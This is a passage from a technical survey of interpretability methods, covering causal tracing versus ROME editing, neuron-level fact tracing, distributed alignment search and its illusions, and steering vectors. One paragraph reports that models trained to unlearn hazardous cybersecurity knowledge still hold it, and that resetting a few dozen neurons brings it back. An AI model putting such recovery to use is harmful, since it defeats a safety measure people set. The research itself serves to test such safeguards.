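That match was between the average tracing effect and the average success of an edit. Both averages can peak in the middle layers even if the tracing result for any given fact doesn't predict where an edit will work. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, already completed correctly.

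For each fact, they ran ROME separately at nine layers. They measured success with the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. They rescaled the tracing effect similarly, so 0 means restoring the activations did nothing and 1 means it brought back the original probability. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, so a peak at one layer refers to a small range of layers.

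For many facts, the tracing effect was largest in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of 4 to 9 where researchers usually edited GPT-J. ROME still worked on these facts. At layer 6, ROME's default, the average rewrite score was 99%, and the correlation between the score and the tracing effect was −0.13. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

They then used linear regression to see what predicts the rewrite score:

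| Predictors | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit will work. The figures for ROME alone are weaker evidence for this, because its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. ROME probably fails at the last layer because it writes at the subject's token, and after the final layer no attention remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

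Other experiments make this ceiling a less likely explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing the true fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty of room for tracing to help, but adding the tracing effect raised the figure by at most 3.2 points. The largest gain came from a task they built to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they measured tracing only at the last subject token.

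### Why both results can hold

Consider a toy model with three MLP layers that keeps a running score for Seattle and one for Paris. Only layer 2 stores the fact. When the stream identifies the Space Needle, layer 2 adds 1 to Seattle's score, and in the noisy run it adds nothing. The other two layers never add anything. Four experiments on this model give:

| Experiment | At layer 1 | At layer 2 | At layer 3 |
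|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the stream after this layer: Seattle's score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with later MLPs frozen at their noisy values | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Restore only this MLP's output: Seattle's score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit this layer's weights to add 3 to Paris: Paris's lead over Seattle | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Restoring the stream works everywhere, because each state carries either the answer or what later layers need to compute it. Restoring a single MLP's output correctly identifies layer 2 as the one that stores the fact. But the weight edit works equally well at all three layers, because it only has to outweigh the stored fact, without changing it. Even a perfect method for locating facts therefore wouldn't help choose which layer of this model to edit.

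Hase and colleagues explain their results similarly. Information builds up gradually across layers, and an edit to one layer can override what several layers before or after it contribute. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit is therefore not extra evidence about where the fact was originally stored, although Meng and colleagues had used it that way.

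The two teams disagree less than this suggests. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, partly because earlier work had found that reordering a transformer's layers made little difference to its behaviour. Hase and colleagues, however, thought their own explanation would be surprising if true, because swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. They also credited causal tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average, and with helping to reveal what MLPs do there.

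More recent evidence is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well beyond the layers with large tracing effects. The LLaDA result suggests that tracing can help in choosing a default layer to edit. It doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, whose main claim was about differences between individual facts.

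### Tracing facts through individual neurons

Whole layers are coarse units. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer factual recall at the level of neurons, but most interpretability research moved to trained features. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attempt at the neuron level, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026).

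Earlier studies mostly described neurons by the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, using a tool called the J-lens to translate it into words the model might produce. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

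To test which neurons a fact depends on, researchers switched neurons off and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), it took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons to eliminate the right answer for 15 of the 18 facts tested. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as more neurons were switched off. A model of this size has about 460,000 neurons, so 273 is 0.06% of the total. Some of the neurons may matter only once others are switched off, like GPT-2's backup heads, so the counts may not match the number used in ordinary recall.

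Shone and Dunlap conclude that a model recalls a fact through several paths, and that the neurons along these paths generally represent concepts related to the fact. When they intervened on the neurons that help the model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model output "Jorge Luis Borges" instead. One would expect this if the edit removed the author's identity but left other paths supplying something like "famous Latin American writer". It would be much harder to explain if the model stored the fact as a single entry in a table.

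They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. When they moved outputs to other layers, most still raised the scores of words for the same concept. This suggests an answer to the puzzle that Hase and colleagues left open. If a vector for "Paris" affects later layers in much the same way wherever it enters the stream, an edit can work in many places. But the evidence comes from different models, and none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

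Weight changes can also hide a fact without removing it. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examines models that others had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Some scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the written answers instead of asking for a letter, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning, according to 新智元. With four of the training methods, the right answer seemed to emerge partway through the layers and then rank below other answers near the output. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again.

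### Effect, route and computation

All of these studies show effects, but they differ in how much they show about the route from the intervention to the output. Meng and colleagues' best evidence about the route is the test with frozen MLPs, which shows that the effect of restoring an early layer depends on later MLPs at the same token. The test doesn't identify which attention heads then carry the answer to the end of the prompt. Hase and colleagues compared two kinds of intervention and found that the effect of one barely predicts the effect of the other, but they didn't try to trace a route. Shone and Dunlap trace the route in more detail, down to sets of individual neurons.

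How the model computes the answer is the least settled question. ROME's success only weakly supports the lookup-table account, because the search for v\* only has to find a vector that the later layers will turn into "Paris", and in the toy model such a vector exists even at layers that store nothing. The neuron readings are more informative because they describe what each neuron contributes to the answer. But knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain how earlier layers turned a question about the fourth Gospel into the input that activates it.

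## Learned subspaces that change the output more than the whole activation does

When Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream, they patched entire vectors, which hold a lot of information besides the fact being studied. To find the part of a vector that carries one piece of information, researchers can train a direction and patch only along it. This often changes the output more than patching the entire vector, even though the full patch also replaces the component along that direction. Researchers disagree about whether patching along these directions reveals pathways the model already uses or creates new ones.

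### Comparing a network with an algorithm

An interchange intervention is activation patching used to test a prediction. The researcher first writes a simple algorithm, called a high-level causal model, that could solve the task. For GPT-2's name task, the algorithm could have one intermediate variable, P, which records whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. The algorithm determines P and then outputs the name in the other position.

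Suppose the base prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source prompt is the same except that it starts "Then, John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary", but P is "second" for the base prompt and "first" for the source prompt. If we run the algorithm on the base prompt with P set to "first", it outputs "John". The researcher runs the network on the base prompt, copies in the part of the source run's state that supposedly holds P, and checks whether the network also answers "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree.

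This test is central to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately simplifies a detailed one. The case for the test is strong because the network can't pass by copying the source run's answer. It has to give an answer that it gives on neither prompt alone. Geiger and colleagues add that researchers can hold such claims to a very strict standard because they can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with weather or economies. If the algorithm predicts the result of every swap, the patched part behaves just as P should. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that at 100% accuracy, the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour "under the set of interventions we perform".

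### Distributed alignment search

The hard part is finding where the network holds P, since no single neuron may correspond to it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction for this purpose. With h_b and h_s as the base and source runs' vectors at the same place, it replaces h_b with

h_b + d dᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where d is a vector of length 1. The number dᵀ(h_s − h_b) is how far apart the two runs are along d. The patch moves the base state by that amount along d and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. The size of the edit therefore depends on both prompts, unlike with a steering vector, which is the same for every prompt even when researchers train it by gradient descent.

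Training starts from a random direction d and adjusts it while the model's weights stay fixed. The usual objective is cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability for the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure accuracy on new prompt pairs. To find a larger subspace, they train several directions at right angles to each other.

DAS has found structure that patching individual neurons missed. Wu and colleagues cite a small network that takes two pairs of inputs and decides whether the inputs match in both pairs or in neither. The network followed a simple algorithm exactly, but only along directions that combined several neurons. In Alpaca, a much larger language model, they report accuracies of around 85% on a simple reasoning task, even when the test prompts were unlike the training prompts.

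### A pathway that the unedited network never uses

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch along a direction can produce the predicted answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs its own input. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 times the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning it would affect the output but is always 0. The network therefore passes x to the output through the third unit alone.

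Here are the results of patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

| What is patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works as well as patching the third unit, even though it doesn't change the third unit. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch uses this difference to increase the first and second units by 2 each. The second unit then adds 4 to the output.

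Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for P among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the name task. They measured success by how much patching reduced the logit difference between the two names. Patching along the trained direction reduced it by 46.7%, but patching all the MLP's neurons increased it by 8%, slightly helping the original answer. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of their direction in those dimensions, patching reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%.

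The same method also found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that seems to be real. Patching along it gave a fall of 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the other name on average, and a fall of 127.5% after a similar removal. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and it closely resembled the one that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. This is much better evidence than the patch alone, because it identifies the components that write to the direction and those that read from it.

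Dormant pathways may also explain why ROME can write a fact into a layer that doesn't store it. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's weight changes with activation edits along one direction. These edits almost completely failed without their component in the dimensions that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

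Wu and colleagues see such a direction as a fact about how the network represents information, not an illusion, and argue that the removal test can also reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, removing the part of the third unit's direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction seems to fail the test.

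That result depends on whether the remaining vector is stretched back to length 1. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov's code does this, and they expect it to widen the gap, but in this network it brings the output back to 5. It does the same for the dormant direction, because the network's output depends on only one combination of the units. Without stretching, the third unit keeps 20% of its effect and the dormant direction keeps 40%. The test therefore can't identify the faithful direction in this network, though it is more informative for a real MLP with hundreds of output dimensions.

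Both teams also recognise that the toy network has no uniquely correct set of units. Rotating the hidden layer can make the "dormant" direction the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and that there are good reasons to treat these as separate parts.

The objections to the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. The trained MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompt pairs, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall of about 50% in the logit difference could mean that a probability went from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the starting difference in GPT-2 was much larger, about 3.5 logits, so halving it is a substantial effect for one component. Their criticism of Makelov's factual recall experiments is harder to answer. The researchers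 trained each direction on a single pair of facts, with the source prompt's answer as the target, so a direction that merely copies over an answer would pass the test.

Another possible explanation is that the MLP really contains two signals about name position that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because of an experiment that seems decisive to me: they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect.

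 A direction that exists whatever the MLP has learned can't be evidence of what it learned.

### States that no input produces

The patched state (3, 2, 1) in the toy network is off-distribution because the second unit is 0 for every input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states divergent and shows that ordinary patching easily produces them. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. The paper also reports divergence in real models with DAS, with vectors made from differences of averages, and with trained dictionaries.

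Divergence can be harmless, for example if every later layer ignores the change. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway and the researcher takes the result as evidence of the model's usual mechanism. In one example, a network chooses class A if any of three ReLU units is active. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 for every natural state. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers A, as the researcher hoped, but only the third unit is active, and real members of class A never activate it.

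Such an edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In a larger version of the example, the network normally chooses a third class, C, only when a context value exceeds 1. After the edit, a value of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only lower context values would miss this side effect.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In small artificial networks, the term also helped directions work on classes outside the training set. They caution that less divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

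### How much freedom to give the search

DAS normally searches only for linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between a network's states and an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, under certain assumptions, a map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, which makes the test vacuous. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different internal states, that some internal state can produce each output, and that the network solves the task.

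Roughly, if every input produces a distinct state, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the state. It can then make each swap produce a state that leads the network to output the algorithm's answer. In that case, the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia models for the name task and tested them on new examples. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With straight directions, accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model approached 100% only once the model was fully trained, and its rise roughly followed the model's own performance.

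Restricting the test to straight directions therefore makes it much more informative. But the restriction relies on the assumption that models store information along straight directions, and there is good evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Curved maps might help find those concepts, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

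Even linear directions can give inflated results. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026, *Whose Effect Is It?*) compare every trained direction with whole-state patching, their term for ordinary patching of the entire vector at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base vectors, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, whole-state patching changes the output by w·Δ, while patching along d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). If w = (3, −1) and Δ = (1, 1), then:

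- patching the whole state gives 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2
- patching only the first coordinate gives 3 × 1 = 3
- patching only the second gives (−1) × 1 = −1

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when an activation is split into any set of orthogonal parts, the effects of the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole activation. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

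The first coordinate isn't even the best choice. The largest possible effect of one direction is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

which is about 3.24 here. The direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ, and the direction at right angles to it gives −1.24. A training method that rewards larger effects would move towards this halfway direction, whether or not it corresponds to a variable that the network uses.

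The push back can arise without a separate mechanism in the network. Suppose instead that w = (1, 1) and Δ = (1, 0), so the input changes only the first coordinate. Whole-state patching gives 1, but patching the halfway direction gives 1.21, because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.35. Patching the direction at right angles as well just moves that coordinate back. If w = (0, 1), whole-state patching gives 0 and the halfway direction gives 0.5. This is Makelov's dormant pathway again, since the input changes only the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second.

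### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this on the vector that the last layer produces at the final token. The prediction depends only on this vector, so copying all of it from another prompt moves the output exactly as far as switching to that prompt. They call this distance T and measure it in log odds between the two answers.

They trained DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen models of up to 32 billion parameters. With a cross-entropy objective, the direction's effect was reliably larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. They then trained again from the same random directions with a squared-error objective, which penalises any departure from T, and the effect ended up a median of 3.0% from T.

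Cross-entropy leads to this result because the loss keeps falling as the target answer's probability rises, even after that probability matches the source run's. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between w and the average Δ was 79.7°. At that angle, the formula above means a single direction can have up to about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

Inside the network, the reference varies by place because other token positions also carry information to the output. In six smaller models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Training with a squared error toward T also overshot, because T is the effect of the entire prompt and the patch changes only one place. Replacing T with the effect of whole-state patching at that place removed most of the excess.

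A direction trained to have a certain effect unsurprisingly comes close to having it, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what the researcher trained it to do. A comparison with untrained directions supports this. The difference between the average states of two classes, computed without any training on the output, gave effects close to those of whole-state patching on most tasks.

### Effects where the whole state has none

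At 4,300 of the places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Because some components need two inputs at once, the researchers also tried patching the whole state together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and used the stronger result. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but some were large.

The following examples come from Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first four use the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The last uses "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

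| Place | Whole state | DAS | Share of DAS effect lost when attention is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 T | 0.31 T | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 T | 0.86 T | 89% |
| Final vector | 1 T | 2.98 T | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 T | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 T | 12% |

For the last column, the researchers froze the attention weights in all later layers, so the edit could no longer change where the heads attended. At "cherished", this removed most of the effect, which suggests that the trained direction works mainly by drawing attention to that word. Across the places where whole-state patching did nothing, freezing attention removed 75% of the total DAS effect. Whole-state patching lost only 10% of its total effect across all places. But the result at "very" shows that a trained direction can also have an effect of its own by means other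 than changing attention.

A DAS patch is never longer than the natural difference between the two runs' activations, so checking the size of an edit won't detect the problem.

### Published scores and a reporting check

The excess affects published comparisons. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 tasks, ranks methods for locating linguistic information in models. In its published results, the median ratio of DAS's score to whole-state patching's score was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code swapped the base and source token positions, which affected 19 tasks. Correcting this raised the scores of several other methods to about the level of whole-state patching, but DAS remained above it. Ranking by effect size therefore favours the method that trains for a large effect, which may not be the one that best locates the information.

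A second case is less clear. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8%, on a scale where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%. The range did not lie entirely above 100% in any of the seven models they tried, so the published figure isn't good evidence that such directions reliably exceed the whole state's score.

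Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a trained direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and take the stronger result with its uncertainty.
2. Report the trained direction's effect as a ratio to that result. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
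3. If the trained direction has an effect but whole-state patching has none, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

They also recommend freezing attention in every case. All this takes at most five patched runs per prompt pair, so there is little reason to leave it out.

However, a wrong direction can pass this check if its effect isn't too large. In Makelov's three-unit network, patching the dormant direction gives an output of 5, the same as patching the whole state, so its ratio is 1. Conversely, patching the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in GPT-2 has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%), even though the heads before and after it appear to use it.

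Whole-state patching is also a poor standard when the aim is to change one property and keep others fixed. The RAVEL benchmark includes tests of this kind, which copying the whole state should fail because it changes the other properties too. A trained direction that does better on these tests may have separated one property from the rest. To check this, researchers still have to identify which components write to the direction and which respond to it.

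## A steering vector added at one layer and removed at a later one

Researchers usually add a steering vector many layers before the output. The vector stays in the residual stream to the end, but later layers also respond to it and write their own changes to the stream. A changed answer could come from the vector, from those changes, or from both.

### The vector and the responses to it

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes a steered state as the state at the edited layer, plus the vector, plus everything the later layers write. Comparing this with the unedited run gives, for any later layer:

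h′ = h + v + r

Here h is the state without the edit, v is the added vector, and r is the total change in what the intervening layers write. At token positions without the added vector, any difference from the unedited run is part of r.

Later layers' responses to the vector can become much larger than the vector itself. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that an edit of length 5.0 that changed the residual stream's direction produced a difference of 123.8 by the final layer. An equally large edit that changed only the stream's length produced a smaller difference of 38.9, partly because normalisation absorbs such changes.

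One way to test whether the vector still matters is to subtract v at a later layer and leave r in place. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, both 0. The edit adds 1 to the first, and a later layer responds by copying the first number into the second. The result depends on what the output uses:

| What the output uses | v and r present | Only r left | Only v left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 0 | 1 |
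| Second number | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(first + second − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the effect remains after the subtraction, the responses are enough to produce it. If it disappears, the vector is still needed, but the responses may be needed too.

Subtracting v and r together is much less informative because it returns the stream to its unedited state, and later layers read only the stream. The steering effect is therefore almost guaranteed to disappear. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) subtracted both at several middle layers, and essentially the whole effect disappeared each time.

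### An edit that later layers compute from

Shih and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an edit changes a value that the model goes on to compute with, or only pushes the model towards certain outputs. They began with a task where the two are easy to tell apart. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. Part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred, and the rest is a hidden bit that also depends on their order. They used two sets of rules, from the mathematical groups Q8 and D8.

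An edit at layer 12, on the token that gives the current hidden bit, shifted the stream towards its average for the opposite bit. It changed only 16 of the stream's 3,584 dimensions and did not alter the written text. If the model computes from the edited bit, it should apply the next move to that bit. It did so in 80% of cases for Q8 and 91% for D8, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank.

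To test whether the edit was pushing the model towards a fixed answer, the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, and the model's answer changed to match. They also copied in a state from another example whose next hidden bit was wrong for the current prompt. With Q8, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and the copied example's continuation 20% of the time. The main result also held in Mistral-7B, but not in versions of either model that hadn't learned to write out the intermediate states.

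For Q8, they also found that cutting one attention connection in layer 22, from the current hidden bit to the place where the model predicts the next one, removed 94% of the effect. For D8, the strongest single connection accounted for only 24%, and four together for 68.7%. How the model combines the bit with the move is still unexplained.

A function vector is made by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads that help with a task. Steering the Q8 model with one produced the intended next state 64.3% of the time. However, at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that held the hidden bit, so steering didn't write the bit directly. Later layers may have converted the vector into the bit.

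### Adding the vector and then subtracting it

Shih and colleagues next turned to word tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. Each prompt had ten worked examples with their answers shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrated the task, and the function vector was supposed to restore the right behaviour. Since it worked only at many times the length of the natural change, the researchers checked whether length alone was responsible by trying other vectors of equal length:

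| Vector added | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's function vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Another task's function vector | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| The prompt's own natural difference | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average natural difference | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

A score of 1 means the gain equals that from patching natural activations into all the remaining layers. In Llama, only the task's own vector clearly helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the improvement is poor evidence that the task's own vector represents the past tense. The two models were also tested on different tasks and at different layers, so these results may not reflect a general difference between them.

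For the subtraction test, the researchers built eight vectors per model across four tasks. Seven in each model had a clear effect compared with matched control directions. The researchers added each of these seven at its usual layer, then subtracted the same vector at a later layer, after the layers in between had processed the changed activations.

In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect vanished unless the vector was subtracted late. Much of the effect first survived when the vector was subtracted between layers 22 and 24 of Qwen's 28, and between layers 18 and 25 of Llama's 32. In the main experiments, the vectors were added at layers 7 and 8, so at least ten layers could process them without producing a replacement that preserved the effect after the vector was removed.

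Even the late survival doesn't show that the model had formed a lasting representation of the task. The control directions, which were unrelated to the task, began to affect the answer at layers 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. Shih and colleagues describe these depths as similar to those for the task vectors, though their figures place the two at least seven layers apart. Either way, the control directions also had a lasting effect by the layer at which the task vectors did.

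These results fit both the first and third rows of the toy table, but another measurement favours the third, in which the output needs both the vector and the layers' responses to it. When the researchers added the vector only after the final layer, so that no layer could respond, the effect was −0.03 in Qwen and 0.06 in Llama. They treat the experiment that produced this measurement as inconclusive because a control missed its numerical tolerance, but that tolerance doesn't seem to affect this measurement. If the measurement holds, the vector doesn't favour the right word by itself, and the late layers have to convert it into one that does.

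The vectors may have to stay in place for so long because they come from heads in later layers than the ones where they are added. In the main Qwen experiment, they came from heads in layers 16 to 18 and were added at layer 7. In Llama, the vector came from a head in layer 13 and was added at layer 8. The layers that normally use these heads' outputs must come after the heads, so a vector removed before those layers would never reach them.

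The subtraction could also overcorrect. Later layers often counteract a signal, as seen in the work on self-repair. If they have already cancelled 70% of the vector, r contains −0.7v, and subtracting all of v leaves −0.7v in the stream. That could hide a response that would otherwise have been enough. Shih and colleagues didn't track r through the layers, so their test doesn't rule this out.

A last control tested whether the vector simply represents "correct answer". The researchers assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment 93.3% of the time and Llama 70.3%. The vector's effect did not move with the right answer to the other label in either model, and part of it stayed with the same literal label.

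Evidence from other models is mixed. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a feature's vector from layer 28 of Google's Gemma-2-9B and found that it steered the model about as well when added at earlier layers. We would expect this if the residual stream simply carries the vector to the layers that use it.

But in *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) found a case where most of the effect comes from how later layers respond to the vector. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to report when someone had added a vector at layer 28. By layer 41, the changes caused by different vectors had rotated towards a shared direction. Adding a prediction of this transformed change directly at layer 41 gave a 0.503 probability of a report, almost the same as full steering (0.502). Adding the original vector there gave only 0.326, about the same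 as random noise.

### Vectors trained to improve reasoning

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, with a reward for solving maths problems. The model's weights stayed fixed, and in the main experiments each vector acted at a single layer, on every token. These are the average accuracies on six maths benchmarks, in per cent:

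| Setup | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| No vector, always choosing the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The models sampled each token from the predicted probabilities in every row except the second, so some of the gain may come from making the model less random. In Llama, always choosing the most likely token did better than adding a vector at either of the last two layers.

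Many layers gave similar gains, so an early vector might turn into something like the vector trained for a later layer. To check, Sinii and colleagues tracked the shift v + r through the model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Qwen, the shift from the layer 14 vector had a similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained for layer 15, but only 0.05 with the one for layer 25. The shifts for different tokens also became less alike in later layers. For the layer 0 vector, their average similarity to the mean shift fell from 0.96 after one layer to 0.31 by layer 25.

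Vectors at right angles can sometimes produce the same behaviour, so the low similarity doesn't by itself imply different mechanisms. The researchers therefore trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be at right angles to the originals. These did worse, which is some evidence that vectors at different layers work differently.

The shifts converged again at the end. In Qwen, the average final shifts from every layer except the last had pairwise similarities of at least 0.75. The vectors probably didn't all start out in that shared direction, so the responses must have contributed much to the agreement.

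No layers come after the last-layer vector, so r is zero and the vector acts directly on the word scores. In Qwen, it mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt without the vector improved accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Much of the effect therefore comes from the model continuing from a better first word. In Llama, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

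The second-to-last vector has one layer left to pass through. When the researchers made it skip that layer's attention but not its MLP, it kept over half its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. When it skipped the whole layer, it did about as well as the last-layer vector. In Qwen, they could recover the rest of the gain by adding the vector only to the input of one head's output-value part. Attention weights add up to 1, so the same vector at every position adds the same amount to the head's output, wherever the head attends:

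output = original output + s W_V W_O

Here s is the steering vector, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. The head therefore just passes a fixed vector to the MLP. To check this, the researchers trained a vector to be added directly after attention, and it reached 38.8%. Besides "To", the second-to-last vector favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution". It also favoured line breaks and code comments. The researchers didn't identify which MLP neurons produce these preferences. They also found the middle-layer vectors, which often work best, harder to trace to particular components.

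### Do the two findings conflict?

Shih and colleagues found that the original vector has to stay in the residual stream, while Sinii and colleagues found that the shift it causes soon points in a different direction. Both findings can be true. Suppose the original vector, v, has length 1, and the rest of the shift, r, has length 5 and is at right angles to v. The combined shift has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with v, and removing v turns it by 11 degrees. But a neuron that responds only to the direction of v would lose its entire input.

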